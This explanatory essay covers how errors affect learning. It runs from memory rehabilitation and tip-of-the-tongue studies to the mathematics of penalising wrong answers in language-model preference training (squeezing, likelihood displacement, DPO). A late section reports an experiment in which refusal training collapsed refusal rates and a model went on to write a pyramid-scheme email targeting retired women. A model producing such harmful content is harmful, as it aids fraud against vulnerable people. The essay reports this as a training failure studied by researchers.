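Clinicians quickly adopted errorless learning for people with memory impairments. Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022), in *Memory rehabilitation*, review its use after strokes and head injuries. They report benefits for learning names and word lists, matching names to faces, and remembering to do something when a particular event occurs. But the sessions can be long, because patients learn one item at a time over many trials, and it is unclear how much the training helps with other tasks in daily life. Therapists can rarely prevent every mistake, so some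 researchers prefer to call the method "error-reducing".

Evidence for a related method, vanishing cues, is mixed. The therapist gives as many letters of a word as the patient needs and removes them one by one over later trials. In an early study that taught computer terms, patients learned more over eight weeks this way than by guessing each word and then seeing the answer. But they needed more help than healthy people when the wording of a definition changed, which suggests that they had learned a response to one particular prompt. Hunkin and Parkin could not replicate the advantage over guessing. Their patients improved about equally with both methods, so people with poor memories can sometimes learn from corrected guesses.

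In spaced retrieval, the therapist asks for the same fact at longer and longer intervals. If the patient makes a mistake, the therapist corrects it at once and returns to a shorter interval. Gopi and colleagues cite studies in which people with brain injuries remembered words and names better after practising recall than after rereading them. Patients make few errors in spaced retrieval and also have to recall the answer themselves, and researchers have not established how much each of these contributes to the benefit. A therapist who prevents errors by always supplying the answer gives the patient less practice in recalling it.

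### Words on the tip of the tongue

Healthy people also get stuck repeatedly. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, someone is sure they know a word but cannot produce it. The usual explanation is that they have found the word's entry in memory, with its meaning and grammar, but cannot retrieve all of its sounds.

Many people notice that they keep getting stuck on the same words. Karin Humphreys, a psychologist at McMaster University, suspected that getting stuck on a word teaches people to get stuck on it again. Another possible explanation is that some words are hard for some people, who would get stuck on them again even if they had learned nothing from the first time.

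In *Learning to Fail*, Warriner and Humphreys (2008) gave people definitions and asked for the words. McMaster University's *What's that word?* reports that 30 students took part and gives an example definition, an instrument for calculating by sliding beads along rods (an abacus). Whenever a student was in a tip-of-the-tongue state, the experimenters randomly chose whether the student would keep trying for 10 or 30 seconds before seeing the answer. Two days later, the students tried the same definitions again. They were almost twice as likely to get stuck again on words they had struggled with for 30 seconds as on words they had struggled with for 10.

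Because the words given the longer struggle were chosen at random, they should have been no harder on average than the others, so difficulty alone cannot easily explain the difference. Warriner and Humphreys think continued effort strengthens the faulty route from the word to its sounds, even if the person sees the right answer at the end, which would make this a case of delayed entrenchment.

In six experiments, D'Angelo and Humphreys (2015) found that tip-of-the-tongue states recur after five minutes and can recur after a week, in both monolingual and bilingual people (*Tip-of-the-tongue states reoccur because of implicit learning, but resolving them helps*). Knowing they would be tested again made no difference. But people who eventually found the word themselves were less likely to get stuck on it again. Giving them some of its letters so they could work out the rest helped in much the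 same way.

Jarrett (2015) explains in *Why words get stuck on the tip of your tongue* that, this time, a longer struggle made the tip-of-the-tongue state more likely to recur only when people tried hard to retrieve the word. If effort is necessary, people learn the error by repeatedly trying and failing, and waiting without finding the word does little harm.

Oliver and Humphreys (2019), in *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*, looked for signs of what people learn while struggling to recall a word. They gave 40 students 70 definitions of uncommon words, plus ten fake ones. Students who could not produce a word had 15 seconds to think aloud, and all students saw the answer at the end of every trial. They repeated the whole procedure a week later.

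A week later, students got stuck again on 41% of the words they had failed to find, even though they had seen the answers, compared with 15% of the words they had found during the 15 seconds.

In 22 of the 84 tip-of-the-tongue states that recurred, students also came up with some of the same information as before, and in 13 of these it concerned the word's sound or spelling. Oliver and Humphreys suggest that the mind settles into a particular incomplete pattern of sounds and that effort strengthens the path to it. But most of the repeated fragments were correct. A person who has only ever known the first syllable of a word well might produce it both times without having learned anything from the first failure. They might also remember what they had said the week before, as Oliver and Humphreys acknowledge.

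The benefit of finding the word oneself is also less certain than it looks. People probably find the easier words, which would cause less trouble later anyway. Those who found a word also encountered it twice, once in their own minds and once on the screen. The letter cues provide somewhat better evidence because the experimenters helped people recall the word, but the words people can recall from a few letters may still be the easier ones.

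### Results that point the other way

Other researchers have found that continuing to search helps. In *Word-Finding Difficulties*, Partridge tested 15 young and 15 older adults twice a week for four weeks. When they got stuck on a word, Partridge gave them either 20 seconds to search for it or no time. Young adults were more likely to get stuck on the same word in the next session if they had been given no time to search, which is the opposite of what error learning predicts. Over several sessions, older adults were more likely to find the word after searching for 20 seconds.

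Xi, Gardner and Burke (2024), in *Repeated Retrieval Attempts and Tip of the Tongue Recurrence*, tested 72 older adults with 50 questions likely to cause a tip-of-the-tongue state. One group studied the answers after the first test, while another took two more tests without feedback. In a second experiment, people who had an extra 30 seconds to search for a word had fewer recurrences than people who had to respond immediately. Francisco-Andres (2026), in *Context Got Your Tongue?*, reports that three attempts led people to find more of the missing words a week later than a single attempt did.

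Francisco-Andres's experiment with young and older adults also found both recurrence and improvement. A word that was on the tip of someone's tongue in the first test had a 35% chance of being there again in the second, compared with 13% for other words the person had failed to produce. But tip-of-the-tongue states became less common over the three tests, even though participants never saw the answers. When people found a missing word in the second test, they produced it in the third 79% of the time, compared with 10% when they had still not found it. The experiment did not control which words people found, so these percentages partly reflect how hard the words were.

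The main alternative to error learning is the transmission deficit hypothesis, which *Recurrence and Resolution of TOTs in Young vs Older Adults* (Xi, 2025) calls the dominant explanation of tip-of-the-tongue states (TOTs). It attributes them to weak connections between a word and its sounds, which can result from rarely using the word. A word that was hard to retrieve on Monday may still have weak connections on Wednesday.

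Extra time may have two opposing effects, which could explain why it helped in some experiments and hurt in others. It gives people a better chance of finding the word, which makes later retrieval easier, but those who still fail have spent longer practising the failure. Whether more time helps overall would then depend on how many people succeed. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the chance of success directly. According to McMaster University, Humphreys advises people to look the word up quickly, say it to themselves, and stop trying if it won't come. The first two recommendations fit both explanations better than the third.

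### Wrong answers supplied by someone else

People also encounter errors they did not make, such as misleading hints or wrong options on a test. In 1991 Smith and Blankenship gave people puzzles that asked for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Misleading words shown with the puzzles made people less likely to solve them at first. Taking a break before trying again helped, apparently because the wrong ideas had time to fade.

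Francisco-Andres describes later work by Smith and Beda, which found that a change of surroundings also made people less likely to return to wrong solutions they had learned. Francisco-Andres tried the same approach with tip-of-the-tongue states by changing the picture behind each question. This had no effect, though a new picture on a screen is a small change compared with moving to another room.

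In 2012 Grimaldi and Karpicke compared supplied errors with free guesses more directly. Participants learned related word pairs such as "tide–beach". Guessing freely what went with "tide" before seeing "beach" helped them remember the pair, but studying the wrong pair "tide–wave" beforehand did not have the same benefit. When participants were given the letters "wa" to steer their guess towards "wave", their memory for "beach" got worse, even though they had produced the error themselves. Producing an error was therefore not enough to make it useful. Grimaldi and Karpicke propose that a free search activates many words related to "tide", possibly including "beach", while the letters narrow the search to a single wrong word.

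Multiple-choice tests show people several wrong answers alongside the right one. In 2005 Roediger and Marsh gave students such a test without feedback, then asked for the answers without options and warned them not to guess. The first test helped students recall right answers, but it also led them to give some of the wrong options as answers. The more wrong options they had read, the smaller the benefit and the more often they gave wrong options as answers. Average scores still improved, so a teacher looking only at those would have missed the new false beliefs.

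Feedback makes students less likely to repeat wrong options from a multiple-choice test. In 2008, Butler and Roediger had students read passages and take a multiple-choice test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. On a later test that listed no options, both kinds of feedback led students to give more right answers and fewer of the wrong options from the first test.

### What separates help from harm in people

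No experiment has varied all of the relevant conditions together, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. An error is more likely to help a person learn when:

- The person gets the right answer. The evidence for this is the strongest, but recurring tip-of-the-tongue states show that seeing the answer is sometimes not enough.
- The error is the person's own, and comes from a free search for the answer. A wrong word that someone else supplies, or steers the person towards, is less useful and can do harm.
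- The error is related to the answer in meaning. Sharing a few letters with it does not seem to help.
- The person remembers that it was an error. The best evidence comes from people with amnesia, whose brain injuries may affect learning in other ways too.
- The person practises the correction by producing it again. This can stop confident errors from returning, and recall practice also helps people with brain injuries.

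## The mathematics of pushing down a wrong answer

Like a teacher who says only "wrong", a penalty on a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. In a language model, though, we can calculate which answers the penalty makes more likely, because that depends on the formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities.

### One penalty and four answers

For each possible next token, a model computes a score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total:

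p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. All the tokens share the denominator, so raising one score lowers the probability of every other token.

Suppose a training step penalises token y by lowering the logarithm of its probability, which equals z_y minus the logarithm of the denominator. The slope of this quantity is 1 − p_y with respect to the token's own score and −p_i with respect to any other score. Moving every score against its slope, with a step size of η (the Greek letter eta), gives two rules:

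- The score of every other token rises by η × p_i.
- The score of the penalised token changes by η × p_y − η.

Each score therefore rises by the step size times its token's probability, and the penalised token's score also falls by the full step size. The other scores rise because a larger denominator also makes the penalised answer less likely, and raising the highest score enlarges the denominator most.

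Suppose a model has only four possible answers to 17 × 24, each a single token, and the step size is 1. The table compares how the probabilities change after a penalty on 428, the least likely answer, and after a penalty on 398, the model's usual wrong answer.

| Answer | Before | After penalising 428 | After penalising 398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 408 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
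| 418 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 428 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Penalizing 398 raises the probability of every other answer, while penalizing 428 raises only the probability of 398. In the second case, the correct answer loses probability even though its score goes up.

This happens because adding s to an answer's score multiplies its term in the softmax by e^s. The answer gains probability only if that multiplier is above the average for all the answers, weighted by their old probabilities. When the step penalises 428, the multipliers for the four answers are 1.82, 1.28, 1.11 and 0.39, and the average is 1.54, so only 398 gains probability. When the step penalises 398, that answer's large share of the probability pulls the average down to 0.89. The other three answers all have multipliers above 1, so they all gain probability.

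In a small training step, penalising one answer raises the probability of another exactly when their two probabilities add up to more than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the model's answers are. It is 0.25 when four answers are equally likely and close to 1 when one answer has nearly all the probability. In the example it is 0.435, so the probability of 408 rises only if the penalised answer has a probability above 0.185. Of the three wrong answers, only 398 has a probability that high.

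Penalizing a data set of another model's wrong answers, most of them 428, can therefore entrench this model's own error, 398, at the expense of 408. The same arithmetic helps when the model is usually right. If 408 had started with a probability of 0.60, a penalty on 428 would have strengthened it.

Penalising the habitual error has a weakness too, since most of the freed probability goes to the runner-up. In the example the runner-up is correct, and a second penalty on 398 lowers it to 0.27 and raises 408 to 0.53. If 418 and 408 had started with each other's probabilities, the same two steps would mostly have replaced one wrong answer with another, making 418 the usual answer and leaving 408 at only 0.14.

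### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this pattern the squeezing effect. They prove that a negative gradient always lowers the probability of the penalised answer and always raises that of whichever other answer was most likely before the step. If all answers start equally likely, the others share the gain equally. The more concentrated the starting probabilities are, and the less likely the penalised answer is, the more the remaining answers tend to lose probability too.

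The proof covers a simplified model that chooses among fixed options and trains only its last layer. The scores in this model move exactly as in the example, except that the step size also depends on the numbers that represent the question. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced the effect in a model of this kind with three options. They first trained it towards option 0 and then penalised option 1. The penalty made options 1 and 2 less likely and option 0 more likely.

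Luo and colleagues trace the effect to curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Ordinary training shrinks the difference between the model's probabilities and the target fastest in directions of high curvature. Reversing the sign of the update makes the difference grow fastest in those directions.

A negative gradient also gets stronger as it takes effect. When training raises the probability p of a correct answer, the push on its score is proportional to 1 − p, so it fades as p approaches 1. The push on a penalised answer is also proportional to 1 − p, but it grows because p is falling. In the example, a second penalty on 428 would raise the probability of 398 from 0.71 to 0.81 and cut that of 408 to 0.14, although 428 had almost no probability left after the first.

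Ren and Sutherland use the squeezing effect to explain why preference training often works better with on-policy answers. A model tends to assign fairly high probability to its own answers, but it may assign low probability to both answers in an off-policy pair. Squeezing is worst when training pushes down an answer that is already improbable.

The answer that gains probability need not be a good one. In a language model, squeezing happens token by token, and a string of individually likely tokens doesn't always make a sensible reply. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

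A penalty on one question can also affect the model's answers to others. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains that the spread depends on how severe the squeeze is, how similar the model's representations of the two questions are, and how confident the model already is about the second. A badly chosen penalty for 17 × 24 might also change the answer to 17 × 25.

### The DPO loss

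In all these calculations the penalty acts alone, with nothing to raise the right answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines each penalty with a push in favour of a better answer. Its loss for one pair of answers is:

loss = −log σ(β × (gap now − gap in the reference model))

The gap is the log probability of the preferred answer minus the log probability of the rejected one. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β (beta) is a positive constant the developer chooses.

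The loss depends on the two probabilities only through the gap, so it was the same in the two runs compared earlier, although one was a correction and the other a displacement. With β at 0.1, it would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.59 in both. A run that ended with 408 at 0.03 and 398 at 0.01 would have the same loss, even with 96% of the probability on other answers. Both answers in the pair can therefore become less likely while the loss improves, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

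The loss does weaken its pushes on the preferred and rejected answers as the gap widens. Both have a strength of β × (1 − a), where a is the value of the sigmoid, which grows with the gap. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that process both images and text, argues that this weakening is often too slight for "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model already finds unlikely.

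The formula suggests one reason, which is that the brake depends on how far the gap has widened since the start, not on how unlikely the rejected answer is. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so a is 0.5 for every pair, and a rejected answer with a probability of one in a million gets the same initial push as one with a probability of a half. With β at 0.1, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's would have to grow about 3.5 billion times before the push fell to a fifth of its initial strength. Long answers can reach such ratios because their probabilities are products of many token probabilities, but a one-token rejected answer would have to become almost impossible.

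### When the preferred answer cancels the squeeze

Pairing the rejected answer with a preferred one makes a large difference in the four-answer example. Suppose training rejects 428 again but now also prefers 408, with a push of 1 on each. The preference raises 408's score by 1 and lowers every answer's score by that answer's probability. The penalty lowers 428's score by 1 and raises every answer's score by that answer's probability, so the changes that depend on probability cancel. The score of 408 therefore rises by 1, the score of 428 falls by 1, and the other two stay the same.

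| Answer | Before | After penalising 428 alone | After preferring 408 to 428 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 408 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 418 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 428 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both cases reject the same answer, but also supplying the right answer corrects 398 instead of entrenching it. Reinforcement learning can penalize a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

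Razin and colleagues prove that, in the setting of Ren and Sutherland's proof, the preferred answer can never lose probability if training uses one question and a pair of one-token answers. This makes it harder to argue that squeezing causes likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred answers during preference training. Some papers, including Luo and colleagues', use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably. Razin and colleagues' proof is a good reason to distinguish them, because a negative gradient on its own can squeeze even when the full preference loss doesn't lower the preferred answer's probability.

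Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the text before them is identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the preceding text differs, as it usually does in longer answers. Suppose a model writes its answers one digit at a time and is trained to prefer 408 to 398. The first digits, 4 and 3, follow the same question, so their pushes cancel as in the table. The second digits follow different text, so after "3", training lowers the probability of "9" without raising any particular digit in its place. An answer of several hundred tokens can contain hundreds of these unpaired penalties, and those on improbable tokens will cause squeezing.

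The thesis sums up the long-run difference as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." A sentence can have many acceptable continuations, so training on preferred answers raises the probability of many different tokens. Penalizing many different tokens repeatedly shifts probability to the same few tokens that were already most likely.

A small simulation in the thesis supports this. The model had a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicted each one from the token before it, using fixed random features. The preferred and rejected sequences were also random and had equal lengths. Training only on the preferred sequences spread the model's probability more evenly across tokens. Adding equally strong penalties on the rejected ones concentrated it, though the most likely token sometimes changed during the run. Pairing therefore doesn't always cancel the squeeze, but we can't tell from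 random sequences how much squeezing remains in a real language model.

### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

Razin and colleagues give a different explanation of likelihood displacement, which applies even to one-token answers and depends on how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its token unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The score is high when the lists point in similar directions.

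The proof that the preferred answer's probability cannot fall holds the hidden embedding fixed and trains only the unembeddings. In practice, training also changes the hidden embedding. The DPO gradient moves it along the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two tokens have in common, so the movement can favour a third token that lacks the shared feature.

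Suppose each token's unembedding has two entries, one for how negative the word is and one for how typical it is as a short reply. The numbers here are invented, and the unembeddings stay fixed to isolate the effect of moving the hidden embedding. If "No" is (1, 1) and "Never" is (1.5, 0), training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by (1, 1) − (1.5, 0) = (−0.5, 1). Each token's score changes by the inner product of this movement with its unembedding.

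| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | +0.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The step lowers the loss because it makes "No" about 21 times as likely as "Never", up from six times. But it also changes the model's usual answer from "No" to "Yes". "Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so pushing the model away from "Never" pushes it away from negative words in general. "Yes" becomes more likely because it is positive and a typical short reply.

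The entries of a real model's embeddings rarely have such neat meanings, but directions in the embedding space often correspond to features of meaning. Some of Razin and colleagues' training runs produced the same switch towards "Yes".

Their first theorem identifies two factors that lower the probability of a one-token preferred answer. One is the inner product of the preferred and rejected unembeddings, which is large when the two are alike. The other is how strongly the remaining tokens, especially the likely ones, align with the difference between those two unembeddings. A second theorem states that the remaining tokens most aligned with this difference gain the most probability. If the preferred and rejected answers are very similar, the difference may point only slightly towards the preferred one, so the probability can move to something unrelated or opposite.

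Other terms in the full formula push the preferred answer up. One of them comes from training the unembeddings and is the only term left when the hidden embedding is fixed. So a pair of similar answers doesn't guarantee displacement, which happens only if the downward terms outweigh the upward ones.

### Measuring similarity in longer answers

With longer answers, pushing down the wrong answer can also partly undo the training on the right one, because the model uses the same unembeddings at every position. If a model that writes one digit at a time is trained to prefer 408 to 398, training raises the probability of "8" after "40" and lowers it after "39". When the hidden embeddings for "40" and "39" are nearly identical, the second change partly undoes the first.

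A third theorem from Razin and colleagues describes this by comparing hidden embeddings at every position of the two answers. Each comparison has a coefficient, which depends on the model's predictions and can be positive or negative. Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive in the models and data they examined, and they set all of them to one to get a simpler measure. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

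CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The first term is the inner product of H⁺ and H⁻, and the second is the squared length of H⁺. A higher score means that the answers are more similar by this measure, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

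For example, if H⁺ is (2, 1) and H⁻ is (3, 2), the score is 8 − 5 = 3. If H⁻ is (1, −1) instead, the score is 1 − 5 = −4, and the rejected answer should do less damage. The score depends on the model, because another model may represent the same two answers differently. It also doesn't measure similarity in spelling, so a pair that differs in only a few letters can have a low score.

The score is biased towards pairs with long rejected answers. In Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different answers in a common preference data set were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the first part of the formula. Razin and colleagues also define a length-corrected version, which divides the first part by the product of the two answers' lengths and the second part by the square of the preferred answer's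 length.

CHES predicts how much probability the preferred answer will lose, but not which answer will gain it. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the gains that also covers longer answers, but they could not say in general which kinds of answer it favours. A high score is therefore a sign that the preferred answer may become less likely, but it doesn't indicate whether the replacement will be equally good.

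Pairs for other questions can lower the probability of a preferred answer too. This can happen when pairs contradict each other, with the preferred answer to one question rejected for another, but it can also happen without a contradiction. Suppose the data also contain a pair for the question 17 × 23, with 391 preferred to 381 and each number a single token. Because the model represents the two questions similarly, this pair will tend to raise 391 and lower 381 for 17 × 24 as well. If the model already assigns 391 a higher probability than 381 for 17 × 24, the net effect is to lower the probability of the correct answer, 408.

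### Fixed and free features

The two theories simplify the network in opposite ways. Ren and Sutherland's proof treats the hidden embeddings (the features) as fixed. This makes it possible to track every probability through a step of any size, but it leaves out the change in the embeddings that raises the probability of "Yes" in the example.

Razin and colleagues treat the features as free, meaning that training can move the hidden embedding of each piece of text independently. In a real network, the same parameters compute all the hidden embeddings, so a change that moves one usually moves many others. The theory leaves out this coupling and therefore the effect of the network's design. It also describes only the direction of change at a given moment, under very small steps, and not the course of a whole training run.

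Each theory probably explains part of what happens in practice. The fixed-feature theory is more useful when an unlikely answer is penalized on its own, and the free-feature theory is more useful for pairs of similar answers. Under either theory, the training data alone isn't enough to predict the size of the effect, which also depends on the model's current probabilities or embeddings.

### When a DPO step raises an answer

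In real preference data, the same answer can appear in several pairs, winning some comparisons and losing others. For this case, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a DPO step pushes an answer up if its true winning rate is higher than the rate implied by the model, and down if it is lower. The true rate is the average chance that raters prefer the answer to the answers it is paired with in the data. The implied rate depends on how much more or less likely the model has made each answer than it was in the reference model. The push is larger when the two rates are further apart and when the answer appears more often.

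At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the implied winning rate is 50% for every answer. An answer that wins most of its comparisons will therefore become more likely at first, whether or not it is correct. If the data mostly pair 398 with absurd answers, and raters choose it as the closer one three times out of four, the rule predicts that training will make 398 more likely. A good answer can also become less likely once its implied winning rate exceeds its true rate, for example when the implied rate is 90% and the true rate is 80%.

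The rule leaves out how training on one answer affects the others. It predicts that an answer absent from the data will keep its probability, but in the four-answer example the probability of 398 fell from 0.60 to 0.43 after training on a preference for 408 over 428. The rule can only be approximate because probabilities have to add up to one. It is more accurate for long answers, since each has so little probability that a change in one hardly affects the rest.

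Because of the same omission, the rule can't explain likelihood displacement in the simplest data, where each question has one pair. There the preferred answer wins every time and the model's implied rate is always below 100%, so the rule predicts that every preferred answer will become more likely. When Kim and colleagues took a single training step on one pair, the preferred answer did become more likely, but so did an answer with a similar meaning that was not in the data. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many of the preferred answers became less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between answers, which cause an update intended for one answer to change the likelihood of others.

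## Preference-training experiments in which good answers lose probability

In 2024, groups led by Arka Pal, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and Fahim Tajwar all reported that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers could lower the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one.

Razin and colleagues summarise the explanations then current for why good answers lose probability. Tajwar's group blamed similar answers, large numbers of training pairs and models with too little capacity. Pal's group also blamed similarity, especially a small edit distance (few changes turn one answer into the other), and thought that answers of several tokens contributed too. Rafael Rafailov's group suspected the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Pang's group added a term to the loss that rewards the model for copying the preferred answer.

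### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by removing most of the suspected causes. They used prompts in which the model is asked whether it agrees with a statement, with pairs of one-token answers such as "No" and "Never". They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on a single random prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table shows the average drop in the preferred answer's probability and which other answers gained probability.

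| Model | Trained to prefer | Largest fall in the preferred answer | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes"; another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
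| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; other forms of "sure" |

The preferred answer's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. These experiments used one prompt and one-token answers, so neither the number of pairs nor the length of the answers can be the cause. A model with eight billion parameters also has ample capacity to learn one preference. The probability still fell when Razin and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning. Likelihood displacement therefore requires none of these factors, though some can make it worse.

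When the preferred and rejected answers were opposites, most of the probability moved to variants of the preferred answer, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". When the two were close in meaning, some of it moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

The table can make the results look worse than they were, because each figure is the largest fall at any time during training, not the change from start to finish. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" was 0.84 higher after 100 steps than at the start. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five steps of the same training, but after 25 steps nearly all the probability was on variants of "no". The shift to the opposite answer was temporary in these runs. The later recovery may not help much in practice, because developers often go through a preference data set only once, so each pair contributes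 to a single step.

### Which pairs cause the fall

Real preference data contain many pairs of similar answers. UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, contains answers by different language models to the same prompts, and another model chooses between them. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler and the preferred one adds that Dan is the protagonist. They calculated that, for 71.4% of the pairs in UltraFeedback's test set, a small training step that lowers the probability of the rejected answer would also lower that of the preferred one.

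Razin and colleagues used UltraFeedback to test whether their similarity measure, the CHES score, predicts displacement. They ranked the pairs by score and took groups of 512 from the bottom, the top and three points in between. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group. The higher the group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost. In the groups with the lowest scores, the preferred answers became more likely.

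When Razin and colleagues ranked preference pairs by edit distance, the preferred answers gained probability in almost every group, so edit distance didn't predict the losses. Pal's group had shown in controlled settings that a small edit distance can cause these losses, but it seems to predict them poorly in ordinary data, where answers can share a meaning without sharing many words.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026), Pang, Zhu and colleagues, a different team from the 2024 one, sorted the answer pairs in UltraFeedback by the difference between the two answers' quality ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels. The smaller the difference, the worse the trained model did on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. This fits the similarity explanation only loosely, because two very different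 answers can be equally good.

### A model trained to refuse that learned to comply

The most worrying result comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more harmful requests, using unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Both models already refused most such requests.

Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a separate judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same type, a model that scores answers chose the winner.

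Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those pairs, DPO lowered the probability of one acceptable refusal in favour of a very similar one, as with "Never" and "No", rather than penalising an error.

After one pass through the data, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training data. Training shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. One training prompt asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both responses in its training pair were refusals written by Llama, but after training Llama wrote the email.

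Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the drop in refusals wasn't the familiar trade-off between safety and usefulness. The drop also didn't depend on how the scoring model chose between two refusals, because choosing at random led to similar results. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

How far the refusal rate drops depends on the training settings. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate, or step size, at which training remained stable. When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2B-IT with a fifth of that learning rate and smaller batches, DPO lowered the refusal rate only from 80.5% to 77.0%, a change that a developer could easily miss.

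Razin and colleagues also trained the models on human-labelled answers from various other models. With these data, the preferred answers gained probability and the refusal rates did not collapse. This is an exception to the idea that a model's own answers make the safest training pairs. Such pairs reduce squeezing, but two answers from the same model are more likely to resemble each other. The comparison is imperfect because the runs on other models' answers used the lower learning rate.

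### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues distinguish benign displacement, such as a shift from one polite refusal to another, from catastrophic displacement, in which the probability moves to much worse answers. A shift from a refusal to the pyramid-scheme email is catastrophic. How much probability the preferred answer loses doesn't show which kind has occurred.

In one version of the refusal experiment, the preferred answers lost a great deal of probability without visible harm. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The log probability of the preferred refusals still fell by an average of 27.7, which makes a given wording about a trillion times less likely, but the model refused more often than before training. A refusal can be worded in so many ways that any one wording can become extremely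 rare without the model refusing less.

Displacement does more harm in mathematics, where few answers are right. Several groups found in 2024 that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, and Razin and colleagues regard this as an earlier case of catastrophic displacement. They argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic in such tasks. This slightly overstates the problem for worked solutions, since a model can explain in many ways why 17 × 24 is 408. It is true of the final answer, because any probability that 408 loses must go to wrong answers.

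Some researchers doubt that developers should try to keep the preferred answer likely at all. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods with six settings each. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

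Models that gave the preferred answers a higher probability, or had a larger probability gap between preferred and rejected answers, did not reliably produce better answers. A curve fitted the relationship between probability and performance about 25% more closely than a straight line. Shi and colleagues conclude that a high probability helps a model remember facts, while a slightly lower one makes its answers more varied and helps it with unfamiliar prompts.

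This is good evidence that some loss of probability is harmless in open-ended tasks. It doesn't show that the loss caused the better answers, since the settings that lowered the probability also changed other things about the models. Shi and colleagues found that the benefit has a limit. They recommend watching the ten or so most likely tokens at each position. If the model concentrates on fewer of them while the preferred answers lose probability, it is probably favoring tokens that aren't in those answers. If the total probability of the top tokens falls, the output is becoming more random, and the model may start switching between languages.

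*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) also provides some support for the objection. It introduces SquaredPO, a loss that resists displacement by replacing DPO's constant β with a β that grows as an answer's probability falls below its starting value. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts with this loss and with DPO. SquaredPO reduced displacement and held up better over long training, but its general performance was only competitive with DPO's. If displacement had been seriously harming performance on this task, reducing it should have led to a larger improvement.

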